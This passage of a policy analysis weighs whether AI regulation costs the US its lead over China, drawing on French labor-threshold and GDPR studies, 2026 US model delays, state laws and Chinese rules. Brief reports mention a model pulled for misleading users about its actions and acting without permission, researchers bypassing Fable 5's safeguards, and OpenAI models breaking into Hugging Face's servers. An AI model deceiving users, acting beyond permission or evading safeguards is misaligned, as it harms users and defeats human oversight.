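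Simply comparing companies above and below 50 employees would mislead, because companies can choose to stay small. A company with 48 employees has a reason to put off an invention that would force it to hire, since a large regulatory burden begins at 50. Aghion and colleagues studied that choice in tax and patent records for 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007. The share of companies with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, then rises more slowly. The slower rise doesn't appear in British and American data, where no such burden begins at 50.

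Companies in the dip might still be unusual in other ways, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand grew for goods a company already exported. Exporters generally patented more about two years later, but the increase was much smaller for those with 45 to 49 employees.

To estimate the national effect, they fitted an economic model to these patterns and compared France with an imaginary France without the threshold. In the model, the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Unlike the observed dip near 50 employees, the 5.7% estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

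Incremental patents declined, but radical ones, which the economists identified by later citations and the novelty of the text, did not. Their explanation is that a company will cross the threshold only for a gain big enough to justify it. An earlier study they cite compared countries with different job protection laws and found that radical innovation suffered instead, so the pattern may not hold even for other labor rules.

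The heaviest duties in the American frontier AI laws also begin at a threshold, $500 million in annual revenue. The French result suggests that a developer just under that threshold might hold back on innovation, but it is much weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which are far above it. The French rules act like a tax on growth because a works council's budget grows with the payroll. An incident report, by contrast, costs about the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $50 billion.

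### Venture capital after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. It has no size threshold that would let researchers compare companies above and below it, so they have compared Europe with places outside it, before and after the law.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that European start-ups closed 100 investment deals a month before a law and 90 after it, while American start-ups closed 200 before and 220 after. American deals grew by 10%, so without the law Europe might have had 110. The estimated effect is the drop from 110 to 90, or 18%, although European deals fell by only 10%. The estimate is right only if both places would have followed the same trend without the law.

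*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) applied this method to venture capital, which is investment in young companies in exchange for shares. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, 2021). A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The drop was 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Deals for the data-heavy companies began to fall only once the law was enforceable, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause. But some of the effects were weaker after the first six months, and the data ended within a year of enforcement.

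The same economists and Mario Leccese later separated the investors by location in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). They found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, but this was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. American investors also became more likely to join deals that a European investor led. The best-supported finding is therefore that distant investors grew warier of a market whose rules they found hard to judge. Jia and colleagues think uncertainty was part of the problem, since courts had not yet tested what counted as compliance, and the big platforms that start-ups depended on announced their own plans only around the deadline.

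Some of the money that left Europe may have gone to American start-ups. If so, the comparison overstates how much investment the world lost, because it counts each of those dollars as both a European loss and an American gain. But the relative change is the right measure for a contest between two countries.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, compared with about 100,000 in an ordinary quarter. In total, about a third of the available apps left the store around that time, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

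This study has no proper control group, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. The GDPR applies to any developer, anywhere, who handles EU residents' data, so they struggled to find apps that it didn't affect. Over the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in India, Japan, Russia and three other places outside the EU. They interpret this as the law's effect on developers outside the EU, but the numbers would look the same if something else had removed apps from the store worldwide.

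A response from the University of Oxford (2022) proposes that Google caused the drop in apps by removing outdated ones from its store. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps from its store, saw no comparable drop.

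Janßen and colleagues have other evidence that the law mattered. Of the apps that asked for sensitive data, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. But Google had also announced a purge of apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern. The researchers' stronger evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers, in which one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

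The fall in new apps is better evidence than the exits because it also happened on Apple's store, where Google's cleanup can't explain it. The missing apps weren't all junk, since the number that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. But the decline began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing anyway. The law probably discouraged app makers, but the study can't show by how much.

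| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | France with and without its 50-employee threshold, in a model | Total innovation | Down 5.7% |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman | EU and US start-ups, before and after the GDPR | Monthly venture deals | Down 26.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | EU and US start-ups, before and after the GDPR | EU deals led by American investors | Down 20.6% |
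| Janßen and colleagues | Play Store before and after the GDPR, no control group | New apps | Down 47.2% |

### Can rules spur innovation?

Scholars have studied how regulation affects innovation more closely in environmental law than in technology. Some fear that strict environmental rules drive industry to countries with lax ones. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict rules could instead make companies more competitive, an idea now called the Porter hypothesis. A rule forces a company to redesign a product or process. The redesign may save money or improve the product, and being the first to make the change may win customers. The company benefits overall if these gains exceed the cost of complying.

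The hypothesis describes a possible effect but doesn't establish how often it occurs. Bradford illustrates it with Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether they wanted apps to track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply, while Meta lost 26% of its stock market value after disclosing what the change would cost it. But Bradford describes the change as a business strategy as much as a response to European law, and part of what Apple gained came from Meta.

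She also cites work by Knut Blind showing that regulation often reduces innovation in the short term but can increase it in the long term. That is encouraging for environmental policy, which works over decades. But if a country leads in AI by only six or seven months, the early loss could matter more than a gain that arrives years later.

A second distinction, from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, is more useful for AI. He separated innovation that a company can sell from innovation that benefits society, for example by making the air cleaner, but earns the company nothing. A rule can reduce the first kind and increase the second. If a safety rule led developers to invent better ways of containing AI agents, society would benefit even if the rule did not help the United States keep its lead.

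### Bradford's other explanations

Bradford argues that Europe fell behind before it regulated much. Until 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google, the EU had few digital rules, and its 2000 directive on online commerce shielded platforms from liability much as American law did. Europe's rules were also permissive when Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but it produced no equivalent of either company. She adds that the EU's later rules have mostly affected large American companies, which have kept innovating.

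She blames four other things: a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and immigration policies that do too little to attract talent. A European start-up that wants to grow has to deal with 24 official languages and different national tax and consumer rules. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another member state. American universities and pension funds put large sums into venture capital, while European universities have small endowments and regulations restrict what most European pension funds can invest in.

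The GDPR studies are compatible with this account because they measure the effect of one law after 2018, while Bradford explains a gap that was already wide by then. A rough calculation also supports her account, since the GDPR's estimated effect is small compared with the gap. Venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Even if the GDPR had cut European investment by 26% throughout that decade, investment without the law would have averaged only about 0.27% of GDP.

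The causes Bradford gives are not fully separate from regulation, though. Europe is short of capital, and the GDPR made American investors less willing to supply it. The timing argument also has a weak point, since the EU already had a data protection directive in 1995, before Google existed. Bradford considers the directive less protective than the GDPR, but Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar she cites, thinks that if it had applied worldwide, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon." Neither judgment rests on a measurement like those in the GDPR studies.

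Bradford concludes that the United States can regulate technology without losing its leadership to China. This is plausible as a claim about the overall strength of the American industry. But she leaves Chinese regulation out of her analysis, and her evidence concerns how whole industries develop over decades. The United States could keep its capital markets, large home market and immigrant researchers and still lose three months to a badly designed approval process.

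### What AI rules cost

There is less evidence on AI laws. When Bradford wrote in early 2024, the EU's AI Act was not yet in force, and much of the debate over its effects consisted of predictions. Andrew McAfee of MIT expected its "expensive and time-consuming requirements" to reduce innovation. The European Commission countered that without the act, companies would face the higher cost of complying with a different law in each member state, and that people would be more willing to use AI they trusted.

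America's Fortune 500 companies reportedly spent $7.8 billion on complying with the GDPR by May 2018, or about $16 million each. The state laws on frontier AI have different requirements, so complying with them could cost much less or somewhat more. Suppose a frontier developer had to spend $16 million every year and took all of it from its research computing budget. If that budget were $500 million, the cut would be 3.2%. In Li Gan's model of competing companies, losing 2% of research computing power delays a developer by about three days, so this cut would cause a delay of about five days. If the budget were $10 billion, the delay would be about six hours.

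Such laws are therefore unlikely to slow the leading companies mainly through compliance costs. They could cause longer delays by occupying the companies' best researchers with compliance, or by making companies wait before training or releasing a model. An estimate of compliance costs would leave out most of these delays.

But a cost of $16 million would put most start-ups out of business, and Bradford accepts that the GDPR burdened small technology companies more than large ones. The revenue threshold in the state frontier laws avoids much of this problem. A rule without such a threshold could protect the leading developers from new competitors.

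### Does a patchwork of state laws slow innovation?

Opponents of state AI laws often argue that the main problem is the number of laws. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with a political fund whose first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder. He told Semafor that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would hand leadership to China and create a "massive compliance burden" that startups couldn't manage, but he didn't estimate the cost.

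States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Companies have to comply only with the enacted ones, but that is still a lot of law for a small company that sells AI products across the country. Compliance is simpler for frontier developers because the three state laws aimed at them are so similar. The center considers those laws a coherent regime and expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

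Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders go further in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, published on Schneier on Security. They point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local rules, and that the big AI companies comply with European laws stricter than anything the states had passed by December 2025. This is a good answer for large companies, but not for a start-up that can't afford a legal department. Like Leamer, Schneier and Sanders offer no data.

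Bradford's work gives Leamer's side its best support. She thinks that differing rules often hurt European technology companies more than strict ones do, and that a single law such as the GDPR probably helps innovation because the alternative is 27 national laws. By the same reasoning, one American law would be better for companies than 50. But this supports replacing state laws with a federal law on the same subject, not removing them without a replacement.

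### From small firms to a few large developers

The companies in these studies are very different from frontier developers. The French sample includes only companies that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered it, and excludes the country's largest companies. The GDPR studies cover start-ups and mobile apps, many of them for consumers. A privacy law can also damage a company's business model by restricting the data it sells or uses for advertising, whereas a duty to report accidents does not change the product.

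The studies don't measure capability either. They measure signs of innovation, such as patents, deals and apps, which can't be converted directly into months of lead. The French figure can still illustrate the scale. If a rule made American AI progress 5.7% slower and left China's pace unchanged, the United States would lose about three weeks of its lead each year. A seven-month lead would last about ten years and a three-month lead a little over four. The French data don't show that a frontier AI law would have an effect of that size, but the calculation shows that a slowdown can be real and economically important and still reduce the lead slowly.

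The results on new companies may apply better to AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a small company can still get close to the frontier. If American rules discouraged investors from backing such companies, the harm might not show up in the American lead for years. The GDPR studies suggest limiting that harm by exempting small companies and by clarifying, before a rule takes effect, what counts as compliance.

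The studies are least informative about licensing and pauses. French employers and European app makers had to change how they operated, but they didn't generally have to wait for a government's permission to launch a product. Licensing and pauses delay developers directly, and counts of patents or apps after other laws took effect can't measure that delay.

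## When American developers were slowed

American frontier developers slowed down several times in 2026, sometimes because the government intervened and sometimes by choice. These delays resemble licensing and pauses much more closely than a French works council does. However, they were all fairly short, and most held back finished models while research on the next ones continued.

### A voluntary process and an unpublished letter

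On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because he found it too regulatory, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

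The administration describes this process as voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

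Amazon researchers had reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made that point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had used export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

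The Commerce Department made an exception for "certain trusted partners" on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organizations regained access to Mythos 5.

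On June 26, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small number of organizations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but didn't want the arrangement to become the norm. The restricted phase lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

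Conner (2026), in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The description is fair because the government decided who could use two companies' best models and when. But under a licensing law, developers would normally know which models need approval and how long a decision takes. The administration finalized its framework in August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner considers it an open question which models the framework covers.

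The White House still says AI shouldn't be regulated, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes. Yet it accepted delays to two leading developers when it thought the security risk was high enough. Officials who accepted those delays can't consistently claim that any delay loses the race with China, but they can still argue that a permanent rule would cause longer delays.

### What nineteen days did to the lead

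RANE warned in late June that the government's new limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 during the shutdown, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The timing of these releases is weak evidence that the limits helped Chinese companies, because building such a model takes months and both companies must have done most of the work before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

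The shutdown took a finished product off the market. It may also have slowed research, since Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to their best tool. Even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped, the company would have lost 19 days, about a tenth of a six-and-a-half-month lead, and its American rivals could have kept working.

Chinese developers also lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic had released it on June 9, 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, but it was off for 19 of those days. Moonshot therefore had at most 18 days to train on Fable 5's public answers. If distillation helped Kimi K3, the Commerce Department interfered with that distillation, probably without meaning to.

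ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this would happen more generally. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely. On those figures, holding back releases probably preserves the true gap and might widen it. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because nobody has observed the situation that the 13-to-14-month figure describes.

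The shutdown may have done more harm to American companies' reputation as suppliers. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that it would damage those companies if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A foreign business that takes this warning seriously has a reason to prefer a Chinese model it can download. The number of customers who switched for that reason is unknown. Still, anyone who thinks adoption decides the race should worry more about the harm to reputation than about 19 days of research.

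### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release from February to June 2026. This was the company's longest delay that year, and it came before the government's. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic's staff had the model throughout, so the company gave up sales and public standing more than capability.

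OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model misled users about its own actions more often than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. The company planned to keep training the same base model for later versions, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a more expensive step: OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

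Anthropic's latest delay also affects training. On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down but not stopping, and announced several steps Anthropic had taken by itself. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

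Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The best evidence for the delay is the company's October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In that filing, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed a pretraining run "for more than a month."

| Delayed | Who decided | Length | Visible effect on the national lead |
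|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | Anthropic | About four months | None; staff kept using it |
| Access to Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 19 days | None; some answers withheld from China |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, under government pressure | Two weeks | None |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Canceled | None |
| OpenAI's biggest training run | OpenAI | A few weeks | Not measured |
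| Pretraining of the next Claude | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Too early to see |

### From six weeks to two or three days

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and the gap with China is generally six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, by their modeling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

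The project's model simulates AI progress as AI takes over more of the research. In the model, computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, and AI gets better at picking promising experiments, a skill researchers call taste. With no delay, the project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027 (ronbodkin 2026, *AI Takeoff*). To estimate the effect of Anthropic's decision, the forecasters postpone one pretraining run by six weeks, let all other research continue, and compare the arrival dates. Many inputs are uncertain, so they report the middle of a wide range of results.

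The estimated effect is small because a company can keep making progress while it waits to pretrain. Its researchers can keep running experiments and apply what they learn to the postponed run. They can also keep improving existing models through post-training, which already takes about half of the computing power at the leading companies. New chips also arrive on the same schedule as before.

A much cruder calculation shows how, given these facts, a 42-day delay can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the postponed model would make research faster by a fraction g. The company works at its old pace for 42 days, so it falls behind by 42 × g days of work at that pace. Making that up with the new model takes 42 × g / (1 + g) days, which is two to three days if g is between about 5% and 8%. The forecast therefore makes sense if the next model would be only slightly more useful for research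 than Anthropic's best existing model.

If the next model were a large advance that made research 50% faster, the same formula would give a delay of 14 days. The delay would also grow if Anthropic extended the postponement, which Amodei says it may do. If the company stopped all its research for six weeks, it would lose the full six weeks.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. These moves could slow capability research more than the missing pretraining run does. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low, though he doesn't attribute this to staffing.

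Slowing the growth of computing power would delay developers far more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model that measures capability by the length of task an AI can complete. In this model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does capability, and after a year developers would be six months behind. The paper assumes that better research methods require more computing power for experiments, which rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without extra chips.

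Anthropic's 14-day rule sounds milder than the six-week postponement, but the forecasters expect it to matter more if the company keeps it up, because it applies again to each new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer version, 60 to 90 days, of every frontier company. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits separately with the project's model:

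| Wait before a new model may do capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks 14 days is hopelessly short, supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach extreme capabilities (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the modeled delay is less than half that. Lifland also assumes, generously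 by his own account, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company that decided for itself which models count as advancing the frontier could wait less often.

The dates behind these numbers depend heavily on how the model is built. When ronbodkin built a variant in which AI learns more slowly to judge whether a research result is valuable, the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the project's earlier model shifted its median for full automation of coding by three to five years. Comparing two policies within one model is safer, since an error in the model affects both. So the finding that a repeated wait matters more than one late training run deserves more confidence than the estimate of "two to three days."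 Lifland's reason for the difference is sound, though he wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does and might be inclined to see Anthropic's step as small.

If the estimate is roughly right, the delay could even help the American lead. Anthropic is using the time to guard against theft, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, or about 180 days, and the security work made it two percentage points less likely, the work would preserve 3.6 days of the lead on average. That is more than the delay is expected to take away.

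### Why the lead shows no trace

None of these delays is long enough to show up in measurements of the lead. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's capability spans about four months of American progress, while the government's longest intervention lasted 19 days. A two-week loss would look the same as no loss. The cases also overlapped. Within five weeks, the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, leaving no undisturbed period to compare them with.

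Another problem with the voluntary cases is that companies choose when to hold back, and they are more likely to do it when waiting would hurt them less. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it withheld Mythos. A law would also bind developers when they are doing badly and might lose more customers or researchers by waiting.

Nobody can estimate the harm from a long delay by multiplying the harm from a short one. Investors and employees will wait out a two-week restriction that they expect to end. If a developer couldn't release anything for a year, it might lose the revenue it needs to buy chips, and Beijing would have time to respond by giving its own companies more money. The 2026 cases are good evidence that American developers can survive brief interruptions without obvious damage to the US lead, but they provide almost no evidence about a two-year pause.

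### Rules that ask for what developers already do

State laws have slowed developers even less, because they mostly require what developers already do. The major companies already test their models before release, and thezvi thinks it would be insane not to. Anthropic had a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, but wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. thezvi takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real."

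Anthropic may just have wanted wording that its lawyers could defend. But if the state can enforce only the document the company wrote for it, the company can weaken its voluntary one without breaking the law. This is awkward for supporters of SB 53, who hoped to make voluntary promises binding.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, which goes further by adding annual outside audits from 2028. One reason may be that both already pay for risk assessments and outside testing, so they have little to lose from a law that requires such work and something to gain if less careful rivals must pay for it too. Amodei gives a broader reason for binding rules, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." One company that ignores good practice could endanger the public even if all the others follow it.

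Stein-Perlman pointed out that a rule like this imposes little burden and adds little, and that its value is in binding less careful companies and stopping careful ones from backsliding. thezvi doubts that it would bind the less careful companies, because he can't see how to write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A law that makes each developer follow its own framework doesn't obviously prevent such backsliding, because a developer that uses an exception in its framework is still following it. A law that set the same minimum for everyone would remove the reason for the exception, but it would also be more likely to slow developers down, so it would need a stronger answer to the China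 objection.

### Do such rules protect incumbents?

When large companies ask for regulation, competitors suspect them of trying to keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made this charge against Amodei's November essay. As Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases his argument, regulating companies that can afford large legal teams lets them write the rules and "close the club behind them." Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests.

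The content of the rules is mostly evidence against the charge that they are meant to keep start-ups out. The revenue threshold in the state laws exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties, and Amodei wants federal rules to exempt smaller companies too, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The federal FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, as thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2*. A waiting period on frontier models would also hurt the leading companies most, because they have the best new models to use. A company that wanted to keep start-ups out would do better to lobby for a fixed cost that everyone must pay.

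Thresholds can change, though, and critics of the FRONTIER Act worry that a regulator could lower them. Incumbents also have a head start in deciding what counts as safe, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. If regulators adopt its standards, a challenger will have to meet requirements that its three largest competitors designed around their own methods.

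Le Pogam also complained that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold this power. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls," but the events of June show why Le Pogam worries. Anthropic was able to negotiate directly with the Commerce Secretary to get its models back, and the terms they agreed on leave no clear guidance for the next company. A start-up with a similar model would have to guess what the government wanted, and might not get a meeting with the Secretary.

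## Whether China would follow and whether developers could leave

An American rule would reduce the American lead less if Chinese developers had to obey a similar one, either because China adopted it or because the United States enforced its own rule abroad. American developers moving abroad to escape the rule would reduce the lead further. China's laws, the 2026 summits and a few well-known corporate relocations give some evidence of how likely each of these is.

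### What China already requires

China checks many AI services before they reach the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must decline at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

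These rules are mostly about content. The tests check for political subversion, discrimination, and leaks of private information or trade secrets. Draft data rules from November 2026 would likewise bar AI companies from generating anything that endangers national security or goes against mainstream values, but a company that took reasonable precautions could cite them to reduce its liability, according to 經濟通's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展*.

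China addresses catastrophic risk mainly in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. The framework does not require any company to stop training or withhold a model.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
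|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and registration of public generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Slight; the tests mostly concern content |
| Labels on AI-generated material | In force since September 2025 | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance, revised in September 2025 | Direct, but not binding |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft; exporters must already register | Partial; covers some hacking tools, but only their export |
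| AI law and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle | Promised | Depends on the text |

Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while these rules applied to them, so a government check before launch doesn't always cripple an industry. But this is weak support for licensing frontier models in the United States, because the Chinese check applies to services for the public. A developer can train a stronger model and use it in its own research without registering anything.

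### Copying is slow

Chinese AI rules come out of repeated exchanges among mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) cites work documenting this process by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The central government leaves much of the detail to these experts. Companies can even influence the vocabulary. Sheehan traced "deep synthesis," the official term for the technology behind deepfakes, to the internet company Tencent, which wanted a less alarming word.

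The same experts read foreign laws and can bring in ideas from them, so Beijing could copy an American rule. It could also agree to a similar rule in negotiations, or write its own because it fears the same danger. The difference matters to the case for going first, because copying requires an American rule, whereas China would write a rule based on its own fears whatever Congress did.

China has copied foreign rules before. Its 2021 personal data law borrowed heavily from the EU's GDPR. Its export control regulations include a version of the American rules on foreign-made goods, and Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* says the American rules clearly inspired it. In October 2025, Beijing used similar terms to claim control over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). When the commerce ministry proposed export controls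 on AI technology a year later, it said it was following common international practice, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

In these cases, Beijing copied foreign rules that gave it more control over its own companies or more power over foreign ones. A rule that slowed China's best developers would do neither, so Beijing would have reason to copy it only if it wanted them slowed for other reasons. Beijing also took years to copy the foreign rules. China's data law came five years after the EU adopted the GDPR, and its rare earth controls came three years after Washington first restricted AI chips. If Beijing took that long again, a lead of six or seven months would be gone before its version took effect.

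The Chinese government moves much faster when it is worried. It published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final rules took effect four months later.

### Signs of fear in late 2026

Chinese officials and Party outlets now write about losing control of AI in much the same terms as American AI safety advocates. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a November 16 essay for the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, the models might develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival, and that no single country can manage such risks. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential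 risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, *Qiushi*'s website had published an essay on the subject. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) compares the models to students who climb out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It calls loss of control a real risk and blames the American approach for paying too little attention to safety. Beijing has an obvious interest in publicizing an American company's accident, so the essay alone doesn't prove much. The November essay is better evidence because it makes the same point about frontier models in general.

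Neither essay calls for a slowdown. The July essay says the answer is to speed up governance, not to refuse to develop AI. The November essay argues that every country should choose its own model of regulation and leave companies room to experiment. It blames export controls by "certain countries" for the loss of trust between the major powers and proposes starting cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

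The Chinese government's plans are similar. At a November 3 briefing, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but they would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under looser rules), according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that Bloomberg read the plan as a response to the danger that AI might escape control or help with cyberattacks. But Wang also discussed job losses, deepfakes, privacy and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*.

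China's National Development and Reform Commission had already pledged in July to speed up an AI law, saying that AI should develop both quickly and steadily (钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). In 2024, Chun and colleagues described plans for such a law as uncertain.

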